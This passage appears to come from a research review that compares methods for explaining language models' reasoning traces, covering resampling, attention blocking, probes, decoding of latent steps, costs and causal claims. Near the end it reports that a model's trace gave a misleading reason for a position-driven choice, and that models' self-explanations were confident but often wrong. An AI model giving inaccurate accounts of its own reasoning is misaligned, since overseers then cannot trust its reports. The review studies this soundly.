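Copying activations from one head at a time had little effect, but copying them from the selected heads together reduced the average divergence from 0.387 to 0.242. The scale runs from 0 (identical predictions) to 0.693. Activations from a different problem helped less, and random ones did not reproduce the improvement. This suggests that the copied signal is partly specific to the problem and partly general.

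The improvement is probably overstated, because the researchers selected heads separately for each problem using the same measure they report. A prediction closer to the reasoning run is also not necessarily more correct, since that run solved only 21 of 32 problems. The measure covers only the first token of the answer, and Qwen models write numbers one digit at a time.

Dura and colleagues then switched heads off to see whether the model needs them. The table shows how many of the 32 problems it solved:

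| Heads switched off | With reasoning | Direct answer | Equation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 10 | 11 |
| Selected by copying from the trace | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Selected by copying random activations | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Chosen at random | 12 | 5 | 11 |

The selected heads clearly matter for step-by-step reasoning, but also for direct answers and bare equations. Without them, the model sometimes left out the phrase "The answer is" or confused the problem with the example. The researchers therefore say the heads support reasoning alongside other functions, and don't claim to have found a circuit for reasoning alone. The results also reveal little about individual steps, because averaging by part of speech combines all the verbs in a trace, whatever step they belong to.

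### When the steps are vectors

Latent reasoning models such as Coconut and CODI feed the vector from the last layer back in as the next input instead of choosing a token, so their intermediate steps are not written as text. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) studies versions built on GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B. These versions produce six such vectors before they answer.

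Dilgren and Wiegreffe first tested whether the models need the vectors by making them answer early. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer without any vectors, while comparable models that reason in text needed 47% to 98% of their reasoning to reach their final answer. Earlier researchers had suggested that the vectors let a model search many paths in parallel. That seems unlikely for these models, although Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite evidence of parallel search in small models trained from scratch.

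On arithmetic problems, the models did use the vectors. The researchers read each vector by applying the logit lens and keeping the ten most likely tokens. One problem involves three crossword puzzles at 10 minutes each and eight sudoku puzzles at 5 minutes each. For this problem, the tokens from one model's vectors included 30, 40 and 70, the three results in the expected solution.

A program then searched for complete solutions, working backwards from the answer. When it could take numbers from the question, it found one for 65% to 93% of correct answers, depending on the model, and for 24% to 36% of incorrect ones. When it had to find every number in the vectors, the rate for correct answers stayed at 65% for one model but fell to between 8% and 17% for the other three. Most of the models therefore seem to store intermediate results without the numbers that went into them.

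As a check, the program searched for solutions to other problems and found them in only 2% to 8% of cases. But a solution to another problem is easy to rule out because it usually ends in a different answer. Searching for wrong calculations that lead to the same answer would have been a harder test.

The researchers also developed a method that doesn't require a known solution. It picks a calculation that could have produced the number in a vector, changes one of the inputs in the question, and checks whether the number changes as expected. If the question mentions four crosswords instead of three, the vector that contained 30 should contain 40. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the method confirmed a full solution for 93% of correct answers when at least one of three such checks had to succeed at each step, and for 67% when all three had to. Confirmed solutions were much rarer for incorrect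 answers.

Successful decoding shows that a vector contains the result of a particular calculation, but not that the model uses the result. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge this and cite work by Cywiński and colleagues, who used activation patching to confirm that a CODI model needs its stored results. Decoding may also have succeeded because both kinds of model learned from written solutions. A model that developed its own intermediate steps might be much harder to decode.

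Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Dense States*, build a transcoder into the model, so that its features help compute each new vector. Switching off a feature then changes the model's own computation rather than that of a substitute model. Removing a few of the most active features reduced accuracy on arithmetic problems by up to 16.5%, far more than similar changes to ordinary latent models. But each new vector also receives a direct linear contribution that bypasses the features. In one test, accuracy fell from 40.2% to 35.2% without the features and to 0.3% without the direct contribution, so this model's accuracy depends mostly on the part that the features do not describe. Wang and colleagues do not establish what the individual features mean.

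## Do the methods agree about which steps matter?

Resampling, blocking attention and inspecting attention weights all score the steps of a trace, and each can mislead in a different way. Agreement on which steps matter would be evidence that the scores reflect the model's reasoning rather than the flaws of one method. Few studies have compared methods on the same traces, and those that have report weak agreement.

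### Three methods on 20 traces

Bogdan and colleagues compared their methods using Spearman's ρ, averaged over their 20 traces. ρ is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The last column of the table shows the chance that two methods agree on which of two random items scores higher, calculated from ρ by assuming roughly normal scores. Guessing would give 50%.

| Methods compared | What they rank | Average ρ | 95% interval | Agreement on two random items |
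|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver heads and resampling | Sentences | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 | 57% |
| Receiver heads and blocked attention | Sentences | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 | 56% |
| Blocked attention and resampling | Pairs of sentences | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 | 57% |
| The same, fewer than five sentences apart | Pairs of sentences | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 | 62% |

The agreement is slight but consistent. Results from receiver heads and resampling were positively correlated in 18 of the 20 traces, and those from blocked attention and resampling in 19. Bogdan and colleagues consider the correlations substantial given that resampling is noisy and measures total effects, while blocking attention is meant to measure direct ones. They conclude that the methods support one another.

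The argument about noise can be put in numbers. Random error lowers a correlation roughly as follows:

observed ρ ≈ true ρ × √(R₁ × R₂)

A method's reliability, R, is the correlation between two independent runs of it. Blocking attention involves no sampling, so its R is 1. If resampling had an R of 0.5, the observed correlation of 0.20 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.28. For the true correlation to be 0.6, resampling's R would have to be as low as 0.11. That is possible, because many entries in the matrix are small and rest on no more than 100 rollouts per group. Splitting the rollouts in half would give an estimate of R. Bogdan and colleagues did this kind of split for the attention heads but not for the matrix, so noise might explain a little of the disagreement or most of it.

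The difference between direct and total effects should matter less for neighbouring sentences, which have little text between them, and ρ does rise to 0.34 there. But distance alone could produce this rise. If both scores fall as sentences get further apart, they will correlate even if they are unrelated among pairs at the same distance. Wei and colleagues found with their own method that influence falls fastest over the first few steps, where the correlation is highest. Comparing only sentence pairs that are the same distance apart would be a fairer test.

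The methods agree more closely about which kinds of sentence matter. Plans and expressions of uncertainty rank high both in resampling and in attention from receiver heads. Self-checks are an exception, since receiver heads attend to them strongly but their counterfactual importance is low. These results can both be right, because a check that confirms the answer doesn't change it, but later sentences may still refer back to the check.

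### Links in the text and links in the model

Unlike the correlations, *ReasoningFlow* includes a comparison with the distance between steps. The researchers blocked attention to each step in traces by QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics and graduate-level science, then tested whether the highest-scoring pairs of steps were the ones their annotations link. The scores did better than random guessing, but not significantly better than linking each step to the ones just before it.

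Random guessing is a very weak baseline here because QwQ's mathematics traces average 456 steps with at most about two incoming links each, so fewer than 1% of possible pairs are linked. Choosing the nearest steps is a much stronger baseline, and the annotation procedure may have strengthened it further. The language model that labelled the links was told that the source of a link is usually close to the step it leads to. If it relied too heavily on this hint, the annotations would favour nearby steps and miss some distant ones.

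One explanation for the result is that blocking attention measures dependence poorly. *ReasoningFlow* used the version that averages logarithms, which can hide a large effect on a single important token. It also cites Zhong and colleagues, who trained probes that could reconstruct logical links from activations on artificial problems. The activations contained information about the links, at least in that setting, so a method that fails to find such links may be missing real ones.

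The other explanation is that the measure works, but the model's dependencies differ from the logic of the text. The annotations link a step to what a reader needs in order to judge it, but the model may rely on the format of the previous line or on a phrase to repeat. *ReasoningFlow* favours this explanation and supports it with a manual check of 30 pairs that had extremely high scores but no link in the annotations. Only seven were annotation errors, and in the other 23 the steps had no connection or only an indirect one.

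The check makes it unlikely that annotation errors caused most of the mismatch. It doesn't show which explanation is right, because a faulty measure would also give high scores to unconnected steps. The indirect connections are not clear mismatches, since blocking attention also detects some indirect influence.

### Can a reader pick out the important steps?

Many people who use traces assume that reading them shows which steps matter. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* tests this assumption using four Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters as judges. Each judge received the question, the correct answer, the whole response and one step, and estimated the step's advantage on a scale from −1 to 1. The responses came from the 1.7-billion-parameter model with thinking mode off, and the researchers already knew from their rollouts which steps were consequential.

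Only 1.8% of the steps were consequential, so a judge that called every step unimportant would be right 98% of the time. The researchers therefore ranked the steps by the size of their predicted effect and measured the PR-AUC, which is precision (the share of selected steps that are actually consequential) averaged over every possible cut-off. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.02.

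A perfect score is not a fair target, however, because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts and contain some errors. The researchers estimated a realistic maximum, or noise ceiling, by splitting the 50 rollouts at each step in half, ranking the steps using one half, and scoring that ranking against labels from the other. The result was about 0.6, so a judge with that score would do as well as a second measurement.

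This ceiling is probably too low. The ranking uses the raw estimate for each step, from only 25 rollouts on each side, whereas the labels pool neighbouring steps and are much more stable. A judge given the true advantages could score above 0.6, so the judges may be further from the best possible score than they appear.

The smallest judge scored 0.021, no better than chance. The best, a 27-billion-parameter model, reached 0.065, about a ninth of the ceiling. The judges did even worse when they estimated the probability of the final answer before and after each step and the researchers took the difference. These scores were close to chance at every model size.

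The researchers then trained the same four models as critics. A critic outputs a number instead of text, and learns from the rollout results of many other responses. Training helped a great deal, but much more for responses that ended in a wrong answer:

| Steps from new responses | Wrong final answer | Correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Critics' PR-AUC | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Noise ceiling for PR-AUC | About 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
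| Precision in the critics' top 0.5% of steps | 55–60% | 8–16% |
| Noise ceiling for this precision | 61–62% | 72% |

For wrong answers, the critics' most confident choices were almost as good as a second set of rollouts, but their precision fell to about half the ceiling when they selected 2% of the steps. Larger critics were hardly better than the smallest, and the pattern was the same for responses by an 8-billion-parameter model.

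The researchers point out that the consequential step in a wrong response is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to recognise. This, rather than mistakes being easier to understand, may be why the critics did better on wrong responses. The researchers' other results fit this explanation. When they defined importance by the probability of the *correct* answer, the critics did at least as well on correct responses as on wrong ones, relative to chance. Stating a wrong answer makes that answer much more likely, but it hardly changes the probability of the correct one if the model was already unlikely to succeed.

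Even a very good reader might fail at this task, because a step's advantage depends on what the model would otherwise have written. Suppose two models produce identical traces containing the sentence "convert the number to decimal", but one model nearly always takes this step and the other takes it one time in ten. The sentence may have almost no advantage for the first model and a large one for the second. The judges' low scores are therefore good evidence against using a reader's impression in place of rollouts, but weaker evidence that the text misrepresents the reasoning.

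### Predicting importance from activations

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, has a more optimistic result. It uses a different definition, under which a step is important if the model cannot reach the correct answer without it. For each trace, the researchers looked for a small set of sentences that met two conditions. When shown only these sentences and forced to answer, the model had to be right in at least four of five attempts. The sentences also had to be fairly natural text for the model to write:

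attainability = 1 − (PPL(selected) − PPL(full trace)) / (PPL(answer only) − PPL(full trace)) ≥ 0.8

PPL is perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text. If the full trace has a perplexity of 2, an immediate answer 12 and the selected sentences 4, attainability is 1 − (4 − 2)/(12 − 2) = 0.8, just enough to pass. This condition stops the search from selecting a sentence that simply states the answer.

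The researchers used gradients to decide which sentences to remove first. Gradients estimate how much a small change to one sentence would affect the probabilities of later ones. On one set of competition problems, removing sentences in this order left 23% to 28% of them, depending on the model. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the order by reading the text, 32% to 41% were left.

Removing sentences in random order left 24% to 32% of the trace, which is better than Gemini's order and nearly as good as the gradients, although the random search also tried more removals. Random order was the best of the three for one of the five models. So many traces probably contain several small sets of sentences that are each enough, and whether a sentence counts as important depends partly on which others the search removed first.

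The researchers then trained a probe to separate important sentences from removable ones, using the model's activations from all layers. They labelled the sentences with the gradient method and left out the uncertain cases in between. With equal numbers of both kinds, the probe was right 80% to 84% of the time, while Gemini, given the same text without any training, was right at most 60% of the time. Several controls narrow down what the probe uses:

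- **No earlier text.** When the model read each sentence by itself, accuracy fell to between 57% and 73% on the competition problems, so the probe needs the context.
- **Simple features.** A predictor that used position, length, the amount of arithmetic and similar features did better than chance but much worse than the probe.
- **Random weights.** Activations from an untrained network gave lower accuracy, though still above chance.
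- **Another model.** When a different reasoning model read the same trace, its activations worked just as well.

The researchers take the last result as a sign that models represent importance in similar ways. But the result also weakens their claim that activations reveal something the text does not. The other model had access only to the text, so the text must contain enough information for a trained model to identify the important sentences. Gemini may therefore have done poorly because it wasn't trained on these labels. A smaller text model trained on them did better than Gemini, but not as well as the probe.

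The accuracy may also be somewhat too high. The researchers appear to have split individual sentences, not whole traces, between training and testing, so the probe could have trained on sentences from the same traces it was tested on. They also report the best test result from any point in training. The gradients that produced the labels came from the same model as the activations, so the probe's success could partly reflect that shared source. The researchers repeated the test with other labels to guard against this, and the probe's success with other models' activations also makes it less likely.

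The probe's accuracy of 80% is not comparable with the critics' PR-AUC of 0.3 or less, because half of the steps in the probe's test were important, compared with only 1.8% in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. If a probe finds 80% of the important steps and wrongly flags 20% of the others, 80% of the steps it flags are important in the first case, but only about 7% in the second. The probe's task was also easier because it left out the sentences of middling importance.

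*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, also from ICML 2026, trains probes to predict importance scores measured by resampling. The researchers argue that because activations can predict these scores, the scores must reflect real properties of the model's computation and not artefacts of the measurement. The probes' success does show that the scores are not pure noise, but a probe can learn a systematic error as easily as a real effect. For example, if resampling consistently overrated sentences early in the trace, a probe could predict those scores by detecting each sentence's position.

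### Different questions and real errors

Methods that measure different things can disagree without any of them being wrong. For example, the proposal to convert the base-16 number to decimal ranks highest in resampling but does not stand out when researchers block attention. A search for removable sentences might delete it, since the calculation that follows is enough to reach 19. Such differences may explain why the researchers who searched for removable sentences found no clear link between a sentence's importance and its function, whereas plans score highly in resampling.

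If two procedures are supposed to measure the same quantity but disagree, at least one is inaccurate. For example, an accurate judge should rank steps the same way whether it estimates the advantage or the two probabilities behind it, but the 27-billion-parameter judge in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* scored three times as high when it estimated the advantage directly. The two ways of averaging the effects of blocked attention also summarise the same data. The logarithmic version did worse in Wei and colleagues' tests, so some of its disagreement with other methods may come from the logarithm.

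The mismatch between blocked attention and the links in *ReasoningFlow* could be of either kind, and testing on problems with known dependencies would help settle which. Dalton's results on column addition are encouraging but provide little evidence about distant links, because each carried digit comes from the column just before. The artificial word problems of Puduppully and colleagues would be a harder test, because the quantities needed for a calculation could appear many lines earlier, with irrelevant steps in between. If blocking attention still gave the highest scores to the nearest lines when the model calculated correctly, the measure would probably be at fault.

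## How do the designs differ in access, cost and strength of evidence?

Some methods for explaining traces need only the text, while others need a copy of the model that researchers can retrain. The computation needed for one trace ranges from a single forward pass to hundreds of millions of generated tokens. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the most recent designs, which changes the prompt and keeps the response fixed. The table compares it with the other main methods.

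| Method | What it explains | Unit | What it changes | Outcome measured | Access needed | Distinguishing feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument graph, *ReasoningFlow* | Role of a step | Piece of argument | Nothing | Labels and links | Text | Shows what a reader needs to accept a step |
| Forking paths, Bigelow and colleagues | Final answer | Token | Next token | Distribution of answers | Token probabilities, rollouts | Finds forks within a sentence |
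| Counterfactual importance, Bogdan and colleagues | Final answer | Sentence | Sentence, by resampling | KL divergence between answers | Rollouts | Ignores replacements with the same meaning |
| Advantage, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* | Final answer | Paragraph | Sampling only | Probability of one outcome | Rollouts | Shows the direction of the effect |
| Counterfactual++ importance, Macar and colleagues | Final decision | Sentence | Every return of an idea | KL divergence between decisions | Rollouts | Stops the model from restoring the idea |
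| Receiver heads, Bogdan and colleagues | Which steps later text attends to | Sentence | Nothing | Attention weights | Attention | Needs one pass |
| Blocked attention, Bogdan and colleagues | Later steps | Sentence | Attention | Next-token predictions | Attention | Leaves the text in place |
| AttriCoT, Wei and colleagues | Later steps and answer | Chosen by the user | Text, by deletion | Probability of the written tokens | Token probabilities | Also scores parts of the question |
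| Attention probe, Boppana and colleagues | When the answer forms | Any point in the trace | Nothing | Accuracy of the predicted answer | Activations | Can predict an answer the text has not stated |
| Commitment boundary, Scalena and colleagues | When the answer forms | Sentence | Sampling, by forced answering | Confidence in an answer | Token probabilities | Picks out a single sentence |
| True-Thinking Score, Zhao, Sun and colleagues | Whether a step is used | Sentence | Numbers in the text | Probability of the original answer | Token probabilities | Tests a step with earlier numbers intact and altered |
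| FUR, Tutek and colleagues | Whether the knowledge in a step supports the answer | Sentence | Weights | Answer given without a trace | Weights | Removes knowledge instead of text |
| Steering vectors, Venhoff and colleagues | A kind of step | Labelled passage | Activations | Frequency of the behaviour | Activations | Applies across traces |
| CRV, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues | Errors in computation | Step | Nothing, except in two cases | Whether a step is correct | Activations, transcoders | Uses the pattern of active features |
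| Activation patching, Mehrafarin and colleagues | What an activation carries | Token | Activations | Whether a direct answer becomes correct | Activations | Moves information out of the trace |
| Behavioural counterfactuals, Im and colleagues | Effect of a change in the prompt | Token | Prompt, then activations | Next-token predictions | Activations, gradients | Compares two prompts on one response |

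### What stays fixed

After changing a step, researchers can keep the rest of the trace or let the model generate new continuations from that point. Keeping the rest avoids sampling noise, but the result applies only to that trace and misses any effect the step has through changes to later sentences. Generating new continuations includes those effects, covers a distribution of traces and leaves no artificial gap in the text.

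The two designs can give very different results for the same sentence. If we delete the proposal to convert the base-16 number to decimal but keep the rest of the trace, the model can still use the calculation of 419,430 to reach 19. If we resample from just before the proposal, the calculation may disappear too.

Im and colleagues kept the response fixed and made a natural change to the prompt. They used forum stories about ethical conflicts and added a suggestion that the writer was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 72.3% to 62.5%, although at least 113 of 500 responses acknowledged it. They ran the model on each response under both prompts and compared its predictions at every token. They then trained a small network to edit the activations at a middle layer so that the predictions under one prompt matched those under the other.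 The edits removed 47.8% of the difference, compared with 20.4% when they trained the network to reproduce the activations instead.

The most important edits were often at words from the question and at spaces, line breaks or punctuation. Im and colleagues then patched activations at such tokens in the original model, and concluded that these tokens carry a substantial part of the suggestion's influence. The edits alone are weaker evidence for some types of token than for others. If importance had nothing to do with the type of token, about 5% of each type's occurrences would be among the top 5% of edits. The figure was 29.5% for indentation in Gemma 4, but only 5.3% for full stops and 4.3% for commas in the DeepSeek model. Full stops and commas probably appeared often among the top edits only because they are common.

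Keeping the response fixed also hides some effects of the suggestion. A small change in an early prediction could lead the model to reason differently from that point on, but the experiment continues with the original text.

### Where the labels are contestable

Wei and colleagues' table classifies 13 methods by whether they intervene, whether they are causal, how finely they divide the trace, and whether they are black-box or white-box. Two of these labels are less clear than they seem.

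"Causal" means that a method comes with a causal framework, not that its main result is causal. CRV has the label, although its classifier only finds patterns that accompany errors and its interventions cover two cases. FUR lacks the label, although it changes the model's weights and checks whether the answer changes. Adding a biasing hint to the prompt also lacks it, and Wei and colleagues describe this method as measuring a correlation. Comparing the answers with and without the hint does measure a causal effect of the hint, but it can't show which steps of the trace carried that effect.

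Wei and colleagues' table lists AttriCoT as black-box, although the method needs log probabilities, which the caption counts as white-box information. The table also lists Zaman and Srivastava's study as black-box, although one of its tests makes the model unlearn steps. Wei and colleagues also write that Bogdan and colleagues' resampling method gives no scores between pairs of steps, but Bogdan and colleagues compute such scores from their rollouts.

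The weakest form of access a method can need is the ability to read a reasoning trace, and many services don't offer even that. According to *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (Conklin and North, 2026), OpenAI's interface provides summaries but hides the reasoning text, while the interfaces for Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3 return the text.

Resampling requires a user to supply part of a trace and have the model continue from there, so access to readable text isn't enough. Services differ in how they handle reasoning that a user sends back. DeepSeek's interface, for example, ignores earlier reasoning unless the request includes tools. Someone who edited that reasoning and saw no change might conclude that the reasoning didn't matter, even though the model never received the edited version.

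### What one trace costs

Consider a trace of 144 sentences and 4,200 tokens, close to the average in Bogdan and colleagues' study. A rollout from the first sentence has to replace the whole trace, while one from the last sentence replaces about 29 tokens. If new continuations are about as long as the text they replace, *R* rollouts from each of *n* sentences in a trace of *L* tokens generate

R · L · (n + 1) / 2 = 100 × 4,200 × 145 / 2 ≈ 30 million tokens.

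Deleting one sentence at a time takes 144 passes, plus one for the complete trace, and requires no text generation. The table shows the same calculation for other designs, assuming 10 tokens per forced answer and one minute per attribution graph.

| Design | Work for one trace | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a trained probe | 1 pass | None |
| Delete, or block attention to, each sentence | 145 passes | None |
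| Force 100 answers at each sentence | 14,400 short answers | 0.14 million |
| Resample 100 times from each sentence | 14,400 rollouts | 30 million |
| Resample 30 times from each token | 126,000 rollouts | 265 million |
| Draw one attribution graph per sentence | 144 graphs, 2.4 hours | None |
| Unlearn each sentence | 144 short training runs | 144 short answers |

These figures don't include training the probes and transcoders. The token-level figure is also a minimum, because Bigelow and colleagues draw 30 continuations for every plausible token at a position, and the table includes only one. AttriCoT needs an extra pass for each part of the question that it deletes.

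Together, the deletion passes read about 600,000 tokens, or 300,000 if the software reuses its results for the text before each deletion. Resampling therefore generates about 100 times as many tokens as deletion reads with this reuse. Generation is also slower per token because the model has to finish one token before it can start the next.

The extra rollouts show what the model would otherwise have done, which deletion can't. They also provide estimates for the final answer and every later sentence. Removing an idea each time it returns takes even more compute. If the idea comes back three times, one usable rollout requires up to four attempts.

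Researchers can avoid much of this computation by searching in two stages. Ten rollouts from each sentence take about 3 million tokens, and 100 more from each of the ten most promising sentences take about 2 million if those sentences are spread evenly through the reasoning. The total is about a sixth of the tokens needed for the full search. The first stage may miss important sentences, because the difference between two groups of ten rollouts has a standard error of up to 22 percentage points. Pooling neighbouring sentences reduces that error, but researchers can still miss a moderate effect confined to one sentence.

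### The ladder of causation

More computation doesn't necessarily produce stronger causal evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, classify interpretability research with a ladder developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its rungs are association (two things occur together), intervention (changing one changes the other) and counterfactual (what would have happened in this particular case if one thing had been different). Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. Here is one method for each:

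| Rung | Method | What it can support | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Attention probe | The activations at line 3 predict the answer 19 | The model uses that information |
| Intervention | Resampling | Replacing line 4 makes 19 less likely | This run would have ended in 20 without line 4 |
| Counterfactual | Replaying a run with the same random draws | This run would have ended in 20 | Other runs would have done the same |

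Counterfactual importance is on the second rung, despite its name, because it compares two groups of new rollouts. To reach the third, one needs a model of the randomness in the original run. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) provides one by treating a language model as a system of structural equations, which specify how each outcome follows from its causes and from random noise. The name refers to a standard way of drawing a token: add a random number gᵢ from the Gumbel distribution to each log probability and choose the token with the highest total,

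token = the *i* for which ln pᵢ + gᵢ is largest.

Suppose the model has a 60% chance of writing 19 next and a 40% chance of writing 20, and changing an earlier step would make the chances 45% and 55%. The model adds a random number to the natural log of each probability and writes whichever has the higher total. If the random numbers are 0.2 for 19 and 0.3 for 20, the totals are −0.31 and −0.62, so the model writes 19. After the change, the same random numbers give totals of −0.60 and −0.30, so it writes 20. But if the random number for 19 had been 1.0, the model would have written 19 with or without the change.

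Under this rule, a quarter of the runs that produced 19 would have produced 20 after the change. Other rules give the same probabilities, but the share can be anywhere from 25% to 92%. Resampling cannot distinguish between these rules, however many samples are taken. Saving the random numbers from the original run would resolve the ambiguity for a single token. In a long trace, however, the new text soon differs from the original in wording and length, so there is no natural way to match the old random numbers to the new tokens.

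Joshi and colleagues also place activation patching on the second rung because it lacks such a model of the hidden factors. This objection seems weaker for a single forward pass, which contains no random draws. Repeating the pass with one activation changed therefore shows exactly how the model's probabilities would have differed. For the same reason, Im and colleagues are right to call the predictions they compare "counterfactual", but the term would not be accurate for the response the model would have written.

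### Claims that go beyond the evidence

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 185 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. They found that 53.5% of the claims (95% interval, 44% to 63%) could be read as belonging to a higher rung than the method supports. The share was the same in abstracts as elsewhere.

The figure depends on how one reads ordinary words such as "encodes", which the codebook puts on the third rung even when researchers mean only that a probe can read the information. When Joshi and colleagues excused claims that rested solely on such conventions, the share fell to 47%. Seven language models classified the claims, with moderate agreement (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56 for the rung of the claim). Joshi and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable.

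Research on traces offers examples of its own:

| Claim | Evidence | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is already sure of its answer | A probe predicts the answer early | Change the information the probe reads, or insert an error and let the model continue |
| An error signature causes mistakes | A classifier recognises the signature, and two repairs succeed | Apply the same repair to many errors and to correct steps |
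| A feature isolates a reasoning strategy | Amplifying the feature produces the strategy | Remove the feature when the model uses the strategy by itself |
| A step is decorative | Small changes to its numbers hardly affect a forced answer | Make larger changes and let the model finish |

The first claim rests on an association. Cox and colleagues went beyond association in small chat models by changing the activations along the probe's direction. In the other three cases, researchers intervened but drew conclusions broader than what they tested. Joshi and colleagues call this second kind of gap an identification problem, meaning that several explanations fit the same results. For instance, a feature that can produce a strategy may not be the one the model normally uses.

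### Do explanations help anyone predict a model's behaviour?

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that explanations of models should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They imagine a translation model whose training data includes male doctors but no female doctors or other men. A neuron that makes the model choose a masculine word could respond to doctors or to men, and the two explanations fit the data equally well. Their predictions differ only for new sentences, such as one about a man who isn't a doctor.

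*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations by prediction on a large scale. In its system, CHIVE, a language model searches for odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts, edits the prompts and measures what changes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function with parameters called "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 responses. After the system renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in only one of 30.

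A second language model then read a transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as effective if it had changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it had changed it by at most 15. The table shows the AUROC for 1,294 such predictions about Gemma, with and without tools that read its activations:

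| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With a natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 effective edits.

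None of these tools was designed to explain traces, and the main experiments ran the models with reasoning switched off. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test resampling, blocked attention, AttriCoT or unlearning. They excluded steering and activation patching because a predictor that can intervene could come close to running the experiment whose result it is supposed to predict. CHIVE therefore provides evidence against three ways of reading activations, but little evidence about methods that measure the effect of a step.

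Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with reasoning switched on in Qwen3-8B. The tools again gave no benefit, even on the 933 predictions where the transcript left the predictor unsure. The AUROC from the transcript alone was 0.87, compared with 0.81 without reasoning. They think the visible trace may have helped, but the two tests used different edits. Hiding the trace from the predictor while keeping everything else the same would show how much it contributes.

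A trace can also give a misleading reason for a model's choice. When Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14, it always included *Phineas and Ferb*, and the reason in its trace was the show's popularity. The show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

Asking the original models to explain themselves afterwards did not help predictors either. After Karvonen and colleagues trained the models on CHIVE's findings, their explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. Training a model to answer yes or no about whether an edit would change its behaviour worked much better. But a different model trained on the same examples did just as well, so the first model apparently had no special insight into itself.

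A comparable test for trace methods would give a predictor the scores from a method such as AttriCoT or blocked attention, then ask it to predict how the answers would change if the model had to continue without a certain step. Resampling would supply the correct results, so it could not be one of the methods tested. The trained critics in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* come closest to this test, but they make predictions without explaining them.
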